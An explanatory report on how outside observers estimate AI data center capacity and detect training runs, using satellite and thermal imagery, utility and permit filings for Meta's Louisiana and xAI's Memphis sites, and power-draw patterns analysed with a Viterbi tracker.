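People remember Flerov and Reeves because they were right, so we can't tell from their cases how often such inferences fail. Lowenhaupt wrote that analysts seldom see their deductions confirmed.

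An observer of AI has some advantages over Reeves. The largest AI sites are on public lists, often with their power capacity. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, from a CIA journal, recounts that the Soviet Union built its nuclear cities deep in the forest and left them off the map. The clues to both kinds of site are similar. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA history, the narrator hoped that photographs of a nuclear plant would reveal its power consumption, cooling water, layout and new construction.

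Power supply reveals less about a data center than about a uranium plant. Reeves could estimate a quantity of bomb material from megawatts because a uranium plant does only one job. A data center's power supply limits how much computing it can do, but the same power can train a model or answer customers' questions, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Reeves also had eight months to study plants that would still be running when he finished, while many training runs would end before he had identified half the diagram. Software can now do much of the reading faster, but an observer still has to wait for someone to publish the facts.

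## What satellites show of AI data centers

Anyone can buy a picture of a data center from a commercial satellite company for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines two sites in detail. Older and coarser pictures are free. At ten meters per pixel, they show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters.

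SemiAnalysis sells estimates that rely partly on satellite images and keeps its model private. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, so outsiders can follow how it estimates the number of chips from an image. It starts with the building, then looks at the cooling equipment, uses that to estimate power, and uses power to estimate the number of chips. An error at one stage carries into all the later ones.

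### Finding the site

Analysts usually begin with written information about where a data center might be. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched free satellite images of the county for large areas of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. When a company reuses one design, its sites look alike from above. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, the analysts also happened to find Amazon and Microsoft sites.

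From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, with a very large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Three features together distinguish it from a warehouse. Cooling equipment, visible as rows of boxes with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of similar boxes without fans. A substation, where high-voltage power arrives, is a nearby gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. Any one of these features can mislead on its own. In China, for example, substations are often indoors, and a warehouse may have a few cooling units, though it will also have trucks and loading bays along its sides.

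### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be about as large as the power supply. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit predict how much heat it can remove. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

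total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

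At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts. The match is close, but this is one of only two cases in which they could compare the model with the true cooling capacity. Where they had another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. They had adjusted the model to fit those references, so it should be somewhat less accurate at a new site. They estimate that their figures for IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

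The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the analysts first examined Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. At Colossus 1, which has two types of cooling, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

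Substations give a rough check on how much power a site can receive, which may be more than it uses. A local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation at Colossus 1. A newer one looked about the same size in satellite images, suggesting that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which agreed with the utility's plans. For OpenAI's Abilene site, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

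### From megawatts to chips

Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, has 133 megawatts of IT power, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*. To convert power into chips, the analysts use:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything that uses power besides the AI chips, such as memory, ordinary processors and network equipment. For one recent Nvidia system, they multiply the power needed per chip by about 1.74. If each chip at Eagle Mountain drew 1,000 watts, the total would be 1,740 watts per chip, and 133 megawatts would support about 76,000 chips. Epoch AI gives the site's capacity as 151,000 H100-equivalents, so each chip would need the computing power of about two H100s.

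Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a data center. Unless a company has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers their type from estimates of what the owner had recently acquired. The chip type matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's figures for five sites show. The last column is the IT power divided by the capacity.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Watts per H100-equivalent |
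|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 1,190 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 2,100 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 | 151,000 | 880 |

Horinger has more power than Eagle Mountain but only about half its computing capacity, because Huawei's own chips do less computation per watt. An observer who counted the fans at both sites correctly but assumed they used the same chips would wrongly conclude that Horinger had more computing capacity.

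Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images of data centers reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Results since then suggest they were too pessimistic about estimating power. They were right about the type of chip, which analysts still have to find out some other way.

Epoch AI also puts the cost of Eagle Mountain at $5.0 billion. It calculates this by multiplying the site's IT power by a standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the cost is not separate evidence of the site's size.

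### When a building begins to operate

A satellite image of Eagle Mountain showed cars parked at the entrances of two buildings and colored smears on many of the cooling fans, so Epoch AI judged that both buildings were operating. The smears appear because a satellite's camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, and a turning blade moves in between. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from similar smears and the finished structure that one of the buildings at Horinger was running.

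Turning cooling fans are better evidence than vehicles that a data center is operating. The Federation of American Scientists warns that vehicles only suggest that staff are on site, and they could belong to builders. Turning fans show that the cooling system was on when the satellite passed, although engineers also run it during tests, before all the chips are in use. Satellite images can date the start of operations only to within the gap between them, so if the fans are off in March and turning in June, the data center could have started operating at any time in those three months.

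Satellite images can be more reliable than company announcements. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, reported in April 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and part of the frame still seems to be missing in an August image. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." But it also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase, and the images fit the later date much better.

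These images are most useful during construction. Once a building is finished, its exterior changes very little, whether the chips inside are starting a training run, finishing one or sitting idle.

### What thermal images add

A thermal camera measures heat, so it can show activity that an ordinary photograph misses, including at night. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, taken by the British satellite company SatVu. At 3.5 meters per pixel, the image shows warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu said it also shows which parts of the site were running.

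Thermal images would help an observer tell whether a new hall has opened, but they don't identify what the chips are doing. Rockdale's chips mine bitcoin, and chips training a model would produce much the same heat from the same power. To tell whether a site is warmer than usual, an observer also needs a series of images taken in similar weather.

SatVu is selling a service, and its larger promises go beyond this example. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company offers to detect a site going live as it happens, "regardless of weather," although thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation that thermal cameras measure. It has also described a future group of satellites that could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. With that many images, an observer might notice that a site had stopped cooling down at night, which would be worth investigating, but the Rockdale image does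 not test this.

### How much the public map misses

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The database listed 75 sites by August 4, 2026. In mid-September, Epoch AI reported 86 sites with 44 percent of that capacity, and its latest count is 99 sites.

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing as of December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Estimated coverage rose by only two percentage points while the database gained 13 sites. That change is well within the margin of error, but it could also be small because the newer sites were smaller or because the rest of the world was building nearly as fast as Epoch AI could add sites.

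Most of the missing capacity isn't necessarily secret. The group focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and knows the United States best. Sites below 100 megawatts often go unnoticed, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Many local governments don't put permits online. Some buildings, including those that follow Amazon's standard design, have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them.

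Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest belongs to companies with other uses for it, so the half missing from the public map is not the same as half of frontier training. Since frontier labs favor very large sites, the map probably covers a larger share of their capacity than of the world's, but nobody outside the labs can say how much larger.

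### Where visibility falls away

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that identifies data centers in images of buildings. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, reports these results.

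The sample is too small to place the limit at exactly 10 megawatts. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen, and none of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A high hit rate also means little without the number of false alarms, because a program that labeled every big building a data center would never miss one.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason to expect a limit in this region by comparing the equipment at sites of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100.

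| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cooling equipment | Chance of recognizing the site from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Very large installations | High |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small stands out. The type of cooling at the bottom of the table is found on 43 percent of all American commercial buildings, so seeing it barely changes the probability that a building is an AI data center (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

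Smaller data centers are also more numerous. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide total at 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even a good method would produce many more false alarms among the smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis by Clymer, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

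### From a site's capacity to a training run

Suppose an observer finds a site with 100,000 H100s and assumes that all of them work on one model for 90 days, at 40 percent of a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute would be:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The arithmetic is correct, but actual runs can be much smaller. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that many had used considerably less. The 10^26 figure includes the later stage of training on scored tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a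 post on the discussion site LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

These models therefore used less than a third of the computation the hypothetical site could do in 90 days. The gap is far wider at New Carlisle, a real site that Anthropic uses. At its current capacity, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, fifty times Kaplan's figure. The formula gives the most that a site could do on one run, and several of its assumptions usually fail, so the gap does not mean that Anthropic wasted the other 98 percent.

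An observer may attribute a data center to the wrong lab. Cloud companies rent out their sites, often under secret terms, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can fail to show who uses it and how much of it each user has. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)," even though Google owns the chips. Each user's share matters because a lab can train only on the part of a site it rents.

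A lab does not use all its chips for one training run. It needs many of them to serve customers and others for experiments, most of which never become a product. Some chips sit idle or await repair, and Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average. An observer most needs to know how a lab divides its chips between training and other work. Satellite images do not show this, but a lab can choose to disclose it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures that the company has begun to share with the public, one of which is how it allocates computing.

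The length of the run and the speed of the chips are guesses too. The satellite images would look the same if the run in the example used 40 percent of the site for 60 days, at 35 percent of peak speed. The total would then be about 7 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

Other errors make estimates too low. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed with 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier runs use. That speed is nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so anyone who multiplies a capacity from its database by 10^15 will get about half the total that its definition implies.

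A training run can also span more than one site. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, hundreds of miles apart, so that it can train a model across both, according to the trade publication Data Center Frontier. An observer could underestimate such a run by studying only the Atlanta campus, or greatly overestimate it by adding up every linked site.

People can also estimate training compute from how capable the finished model is, but the estimate can be wrong if it relies on out-of-date assumptions about efficiency. As reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid improvements in training methods for the low compute totals, and argues that the amount of compute is no longer a good enough indicator of what a model can do.

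This makes detection harder for governments. At the speed and length assumed in the first calculation, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, which draw roughly 32 megawatts. That is above the size at which Clymer's program began to miss sites, but well below 100 megawatts, the size under which Epoch AI expects to miss many. The LessWrong post called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large concentrations of chips. That seems right for agreements that would rely mainly on satellites, but inspectors with access to a site or to chip purchase records would have much more evidence.

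## Power purchases, permits and land deals

Before building a large data center, a company must obtain land, electricity and approval from several public bodies. Most of these steps leave documents, and some give the size of the site before builders clear the ground. The records were very different for Meta's site in rural Louisiana, where a utility is adding power plants to the grid, and a site in Memphis, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) brought in its own gas turbines.

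### What each document contains

The table lists the main documents for a site in the United States. The timings are rough because rules differ by state and developers often seek several approvals at once.

| Document | Who files it | When outsiders can usually see it | Numbers in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land option or sale | The buyer, often through a shell company | An option may stay private; a sale enters county records soon after closing, often a year or more before training | Acres, sometimes the price | The real buyer, the use |
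| Zoning change | Developer or landowner | Before construction, at a public hearing | Acres, floor area | The tenant, the chips |
| Tax abatement | Developer, with a local board | Before construction | Investment, jobs | Computing capacity, often the parent company |
| Grid connection request | Developer, to the utility | Often only when the utility needs public approval | Megawatts at each stage | What the power is for |
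| Utility commission case | The utility | Two or three years before training, if the site needs new power plants | Size and cost of plants and lines | The customer's name and exact load |
| Power purchase agreement | Buyer or seller, if a regulator requires it | When a party announces it or a regulator reviews it | Megawatts, length in years | The price, often the site |
| Air permit | Owner of the turbines or backup generators | Normally before installation, so months before training | Number of engines, tons of pollution per year | How many hours they will really run |
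| Water permit | Owner of the site | Before construction or opening | Gallons per day | What the chips are doing |

The utility commission case is usually the most informative. A utility that wants to recover the cost of a power plant from its customers must convince state regulators that it needs a plant of that size, and other companies and consumer groups can question its figures.

Power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy electricity, are harder to use as signals because many are for wind or solar farms far from the data center. Meta had bought 12 gigawatts of clean energy by late 2024, according to Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024), but only 100 megawatts of that was solar power in Louisiana.

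Water figures can help check power estimates. xAI's Memphis site was expected to use a million gallons a day, according to Lockwood's notes on the cluster. If all that water evaporated in cooling, it would carry away a little over 100 megawatts of heat, roughly consistent with the 150 megawatts of grid power xAI had requested.

### Meta in Richland Parish

Riegel (2025), in *The behind-the-scenes story*, reconstructs Meta's Louisiana deal from interviews with 12 people who took part. In January 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana hosted half a dozen Meta executives in New Orleans. Meta wanted a tract of farmland in Richland Parish that the state had bought in 2006, hoping to attract a Toyota factory. When Meta's representatives met Governor Jeff Landry in February, they didn't tell the speaker of the state House, who was in the room, which company they worked for. Landry later had his cabinet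 and key legislators sign nondisclosure agreements.

The first public trace was a change in the law. Meta had demanded a sales tax exemption for its servers. Legislators could not pass exemptions that session, but they could pass rebates, so the speaker and the revenue secretary rewrote a rural broadband bill to give data centers a rebate. Landry signed it on June 19. An outsider could have guessed that Louisiana had a particular project in mind, but the bill's sponsor told a committee that the state was only following its neighbors, which was also plausible.

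A more specific trace appeared in July, when local officials approved tax breaks for Laidley LLC, a Delaware company that proposed a "multi-billion-dollar datacenter campus" under the code name Project Sucre, according to Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break*. Anyone who read the papers would have learned the project's location and rough scale about three and a half years before the site was likely to open.

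On October 30, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve new power plants for one unnamed customer. The application, quoted in Power Magazine, proposed three gas plants of 754 megawatts each, or 2,262 megawatts in total. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* used hundreds of pages of redacted filings to report that the plants and transmission lines would cost $3.2 billion and that Entergy wanted a decision within ten months.

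At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 2,262 megawatts could power about 1.6 million chips. This is only a rough estimate, because a power plant's capacity is not the same as its customer's load. Under the later settlement, attached to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), the plants serve all of Entergy's customers, and Entergy may buy more capacity for the data center. The customer also wanted Entergy to build or acquire 1,500 megawatts of solar power to offset the gas plants' emissions. An observer who added this to the 2,262 megawatts would have overestimated the site's load.

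On November 19, Axios connected state filings that placed Project Sucre in Richland Parish with Entergy's plan to build a gas plant next to its customer's data center in the same parish. The filings linked the project only to Laidley, so Axios relied on a source with direct knowledge to identify Laidley as Meta. A member of the commission soon confirmed the name to a local newspaper, according to E&E News' *Meta goes all in on gas to power a mega data center*, and Meta announced the project on December 4.

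The documents gave the right location but understated the project's size. Laidley's term sheet put the investment at between $5 billion and "over $10 billion." By 2026 Meta had committed more than $50 billion and planned 5 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Entergy now plans seven more gas plants for the site, with a capacity of 5.2 gigawatts, S&P Global reports. The early filings described what turned out to be a first phase, so similar filings elsewhere probably show only a project's minimum size.

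The commission's review left some basic questions open, even though its staff and the other parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information and the hearing in July 2025 lasted three days. Neither Meta nor Laidley took part directly, according to States Newsroom. Consumer advocates tried to make Meta testify and failed, the Associated Press reported, and regulators who read Meta's contract with Entergy could not reveal the details. Davante Lewis, the only commissioner to vote against the plants, said he still didn't know how much electricity the data center would use.

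The commission approved the settlement on August 20, 2025. Beignet Investor LLC, which now owns Laidley, registered in Delaware the same day. Meta owns 20 percent of the data center and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80 percent. Meta rents the site on four-year leases. In *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, Susan Stevens Miller (2026) asked the commission, on behalf of two opponents of the plants, to investigate whether anyone had misled it. An observer who searches for the site's owner now finds mainly an investment firm.

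### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI moved much faster. It had chosen its Memphis site only in June 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and on July 22 its founder, Elon Musk, posted that the cluster had gone live.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis tried to estimate how much of the site was running. It was drawing only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 chips. Patel then found 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each in satellite images, Tom's Hardware reported. These brought the site's total to about 43 megawatts, enough for roughly 32,000 chips. The grid figure was accurate, but using it alone made the estimate eight times too low because the company was generating most of its power itself.

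Air permit applications should have revealed the generators, but on August 1 the county told the Southern Environmental Law Center, which had requested the records, that it had none for the address. Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues therefore counted the machines from outside. Their August 26 letter to the county, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), lists 14 small generators and four 16-megawatt turbines, whose model was visible from the property line, for a total of 99 megawatts. Combined with the 8 megawatts of grid power the site had in July, that could have run about 76,000 H100s, or about 106,000 with the 50 megawatts the utility had said it could supply from August at the earliest.

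A week later Musk wrote that the cluster of 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend. This fits the higher estimate, though it doesn't prove that all the chips were running at once. Musk had previously given an "online" date six weeks before this one. Neither date would have been available from public records.

Hardiman reported in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution* that a local newspaper obtained xAI's permit application in February 2025. The county approved 15 permanent turbines on July 2, according to the Tri-State Defender. That was more than 11 months after the cluster first went live. Officials had said that an exemption let the company run turbines for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, Fortune (2025) reported.

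xAI put a gas plant for its next data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the plant's lack of an air permit, draws on emails between xAI's side and the state regulator. An xAI executive described the plans to the regulator on July 25, 2025, and the first three turbines were on site by August 1.

xAI's consultants wrote in September that they expected 18 turbines with a total output of 400.5 megawatts, and in December they announced nine more. Aerial photographs showed 18 turbines on October 31 and 27 on January 3, matching the counts in the emails. The turbines' output is less certain. The NAACP puts the 27 turbines at 495 megawatts or more, and it rates one model at 13 megawatts, while the Memphis letter rated the same model at 16.

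On-site generation therefore shortens the warning that documents give. In Louisiana, the utility case became public about three years before the site was likely to open. In Southaven, the company told the regulator about its turbines a week before they began to arrive, and there was no public hearing. But the turbines stand outdoors, where neighbors can hear them. According to the NAACP, one nurse who lives less than a mile away sleeps with earplugs. Supplying fuel to gas plants can also create documents. S&P Global reports that a pipeline company is seeking federal approval to supply Meta's new plants in Louisiana.

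### Long warning of capacity, little of a run

Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Land and power documents can reveal a site months or years before construction does. A government that wants to know where the largest training runs could take place in 2028 can learn a lot from documents filed in 2024 and 2025.

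Power, permit and land records are poor evidence of when a training run will begin. Epoch AI used permits and construction progress to forecast that the first phase of Meta's Richland Parish site would open in January 2028. According to Businessweek, Meta said it planned to start operating parts of the site in late 2028. The dates are most of a year apart, while a whole training run may take weeks.

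The documents also don't show what the computing is for. Entergy's contract with Laidley lasts 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, and would cover many models and any other work. An air permit limits annual pollution, regardless of how the electricity is used. The best public evidence that the Louisiana site is for training is the state's announcement, which calls it home to Meta's "largest AI training cluster."

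The most sensitive information in these files is probably the schedule for increasing a site's load, because a large increase could mean that chips for a new model are arriving. Meta kept its energy figures in Louisiana confidential, according to The Lens' *Meta's data center will be the biggest in the U.S*. But even a complete schedule would reveal only the dates when power became available.

### Code names and nondisclosure agreements

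Before revealing a project, developers commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement, according to a count by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby cited in the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that agreements covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew of the plans more than a year before the public.

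These figures show how common the agreements are, but not how often they keep information secret. In Louisiana, the press did not name Meta until about nine months after the first meeting with the governor, two weeks before the planned announcement. The terms of its power contract have stayed secret longer. FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* notes that the developer behind a disputed project in Hermantown, Minnesota, turned out to be Google. When a company abandons a project before anyone identifies it, there is no such story to report, so the known cases probably make the agreements look weaker than they are.

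Shell companies aren't always used for secrecy. In March 2025, a company affiliated with xAI paid almost $80 million for land in Memphis, and xAI commented publicly on the purchase. In Southaven, the owner on paper was MZX Tech LLC, but the xAI executive who wrote to the regulator also appeared as an officer of MZX Tech in correspondence about a stormwater permit.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Entergy and Louisiana's economic development agency told the Associated Press that nondisclosure agreements are standard and protect sensitive business data. One commissioner said that publishing Meta's job and electricity figures would have "a chilling effect" on companies considering the state. Landowners may also charge a known buyer more, and Meta wanted to buy parcels next to the state's tract from a local family.

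Residents object that they learn of a project after officials have settled its terms. In Louisiana, critics fear that other customers will pay for the power plants if Meta leaves, though Entergy says its contract largely protects them. Even the sponsor of the rewritten broadband bill said, "We were nervous because we couldn't answer a lot of questions." In Memphis, which already failed the federal smog standard, the main complaint was air pollution. The Greater Memphis Chamber praised the county's permit for balancing growth with the environment.

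Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against these nondisclosure agreements, but by August 21, 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure (Amy Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) would void the agreements and require officials to publish them. Wisconsin's bill would ban them but keep protections for trade secrets. A Minnesota bill with support from both parties passed a House committee in March (League of Minnesota Cities, *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*). In North Dakota, the governor joined industry and development groups in opposing a ban (Beach, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*, 2026).

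A ban would affect a lab mostly by letting rivals learn some months sooner that it was behind a site. It would matter more to residents, who could question the company before the vote.

The practice continues in Louisiana, where Entergy applied on March 25, 2026, to build more power infrastructure for a "new customer" in the northeast of the state. Its public notice omits the customer's name and the number of megawatts, and directs anyone who wants to read the application to the commission's records office in Baton Rouge.

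## The electrical pattern of a cluster that is training

Permits and power contracts show how much electricity a site can draw, but not when a run begins. Second-by-second measurements of the draw can reveal more. Thousands of chips that train one model work and pause together, so the building's power rises and falls with them. This pattern is a side channel, meaning a physical by-product of computing, such as power draw, heat or radio emission, that carries information about the computation. It may help show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, which satellite images leave open.

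### Why training makes power pulse

The chips run close to full power while they compute, but many are nearly idle while they exchange results over the network. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply for AI racks, an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when the exchange begins.

Over a whole training job, the drop in power is smaller, probably because engineers overlap part of the exchange with computation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to model a typical cycle. The modeled cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computation fills 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent for the rest.

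The swings are large because the chips' power use rises and falls at the same time. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts in step, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary at unrelated moments, most of the rises and falls cancel, and the typical variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the total would vary by 300 × 100 watts, or 0.03 megawatts, which is a hundredth as much.

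Meta's engineers saw power use jump by tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

Inference has no such shared rhythm, because its chips don't all have to stay in step. Their power still varies, since reading a question takes a burst of heavy computation, while writing the answer depends more on memory speed and draws less power, but these changes happen at different times in different parts of the building. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* charts ordinary data center work as a random pattern across the chips and training as solid bands, because in training all the chips change together.

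### Why companies smooth the swings

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. Nvidia notes that generators can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, far too long to keep up with a load that changes every second. Repeated changes in load can also be dangerous because generators and turbines have natural frequencies, and small pushes at the right interval can build up into a large oscillation. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns that training loads could damage turbines and generators at nearby power plants, though the company also sells equipment to prevent this.

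Ko and Zhu tested the danger on simplified models of two North American grids. Larger sites and more regular rhythms made the oscillations stronger, and spreading the sites out could too. There is less evidence from real grids, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) mentions the lack of real-world data on these fluctuations. Even so, utilities have begun to treat fast oscillations as a reliability problem, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), and *EasyRider* reports that some recent data center projects were not approved because of the instability that training can cause.

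Companies therefore have reasons other than secrecy to smooth their power draw. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues) describes the problem for jobs that use tens of thousands of chips. Since then, Nvidia has designed its newer systems to limit how fast power can rise and how low it can fall. The power supply described in *EasyRider* would spread an instant drop over tens of seconds.

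Meta has tried smoothing on a large scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Meta's software runs filler calculations on the chips when their power draw would otherwise dip. In a test on a large training cluster, the training pulses disappeared from the power measurements, and the software slowed the work by less than 3 percent.

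An observer who finds no rhythm in a site's power draw therefore can't conclude that nobody is training there. If the site smooths its load well, a flat reading is about as likely during a training run as it is without one.

### Finding the rhythm at a building's meter

If nothing smooths the load, a fairly simple meter might be enough to tell training from inference. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this in simulation in October 2026, as a possible tool for inspectors, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They based the training load on Ko and Zhu's model and built their own model of inference, in which requests join and leave at every step and the power fluctuates without a fixed frequency. Each simulated site had one main job, which accounted for 90 percent of the varying load, and eight smaller training jobs in the background. The task was to tell from five minutes of readings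 whether the main job was training or inference.

The rhythm drifts, which makes it harder to detect. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested cable changes the length of each step. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98 percent of the runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

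Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their program, called a Viterbi tracker, divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. The score of a path is:

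score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of how many times stronger the chosen frequency is than the median one in that frame. Each move to a neighboring frequency subtracts one point. For example, a path that follows a rhythm for 36 frames with an average contrast of 2, about seven times the median strength, and moves nine steps in all scores (72 − 9) ÷ 36 = 1.75. The program reports training if the best path scores above about 0.91, a threshold the researchers chose so that only 1 percent of the inference recordings would exceed it. In one inference recording they show, the best path scored 0.73 because it consisted only of random fluctuations.

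At that 1 percent false alarm rate, the tracker found every run when the drift was moderate and 96 percent of runs when it was most extreme. A detection in the simulation therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.96 / 0.01 = 96, compared with 3 for the cooling technicians' night shifts in the earlier example. If an observer starts with a 20 percent probability that the site is training, one detection raises it to 96 percent.

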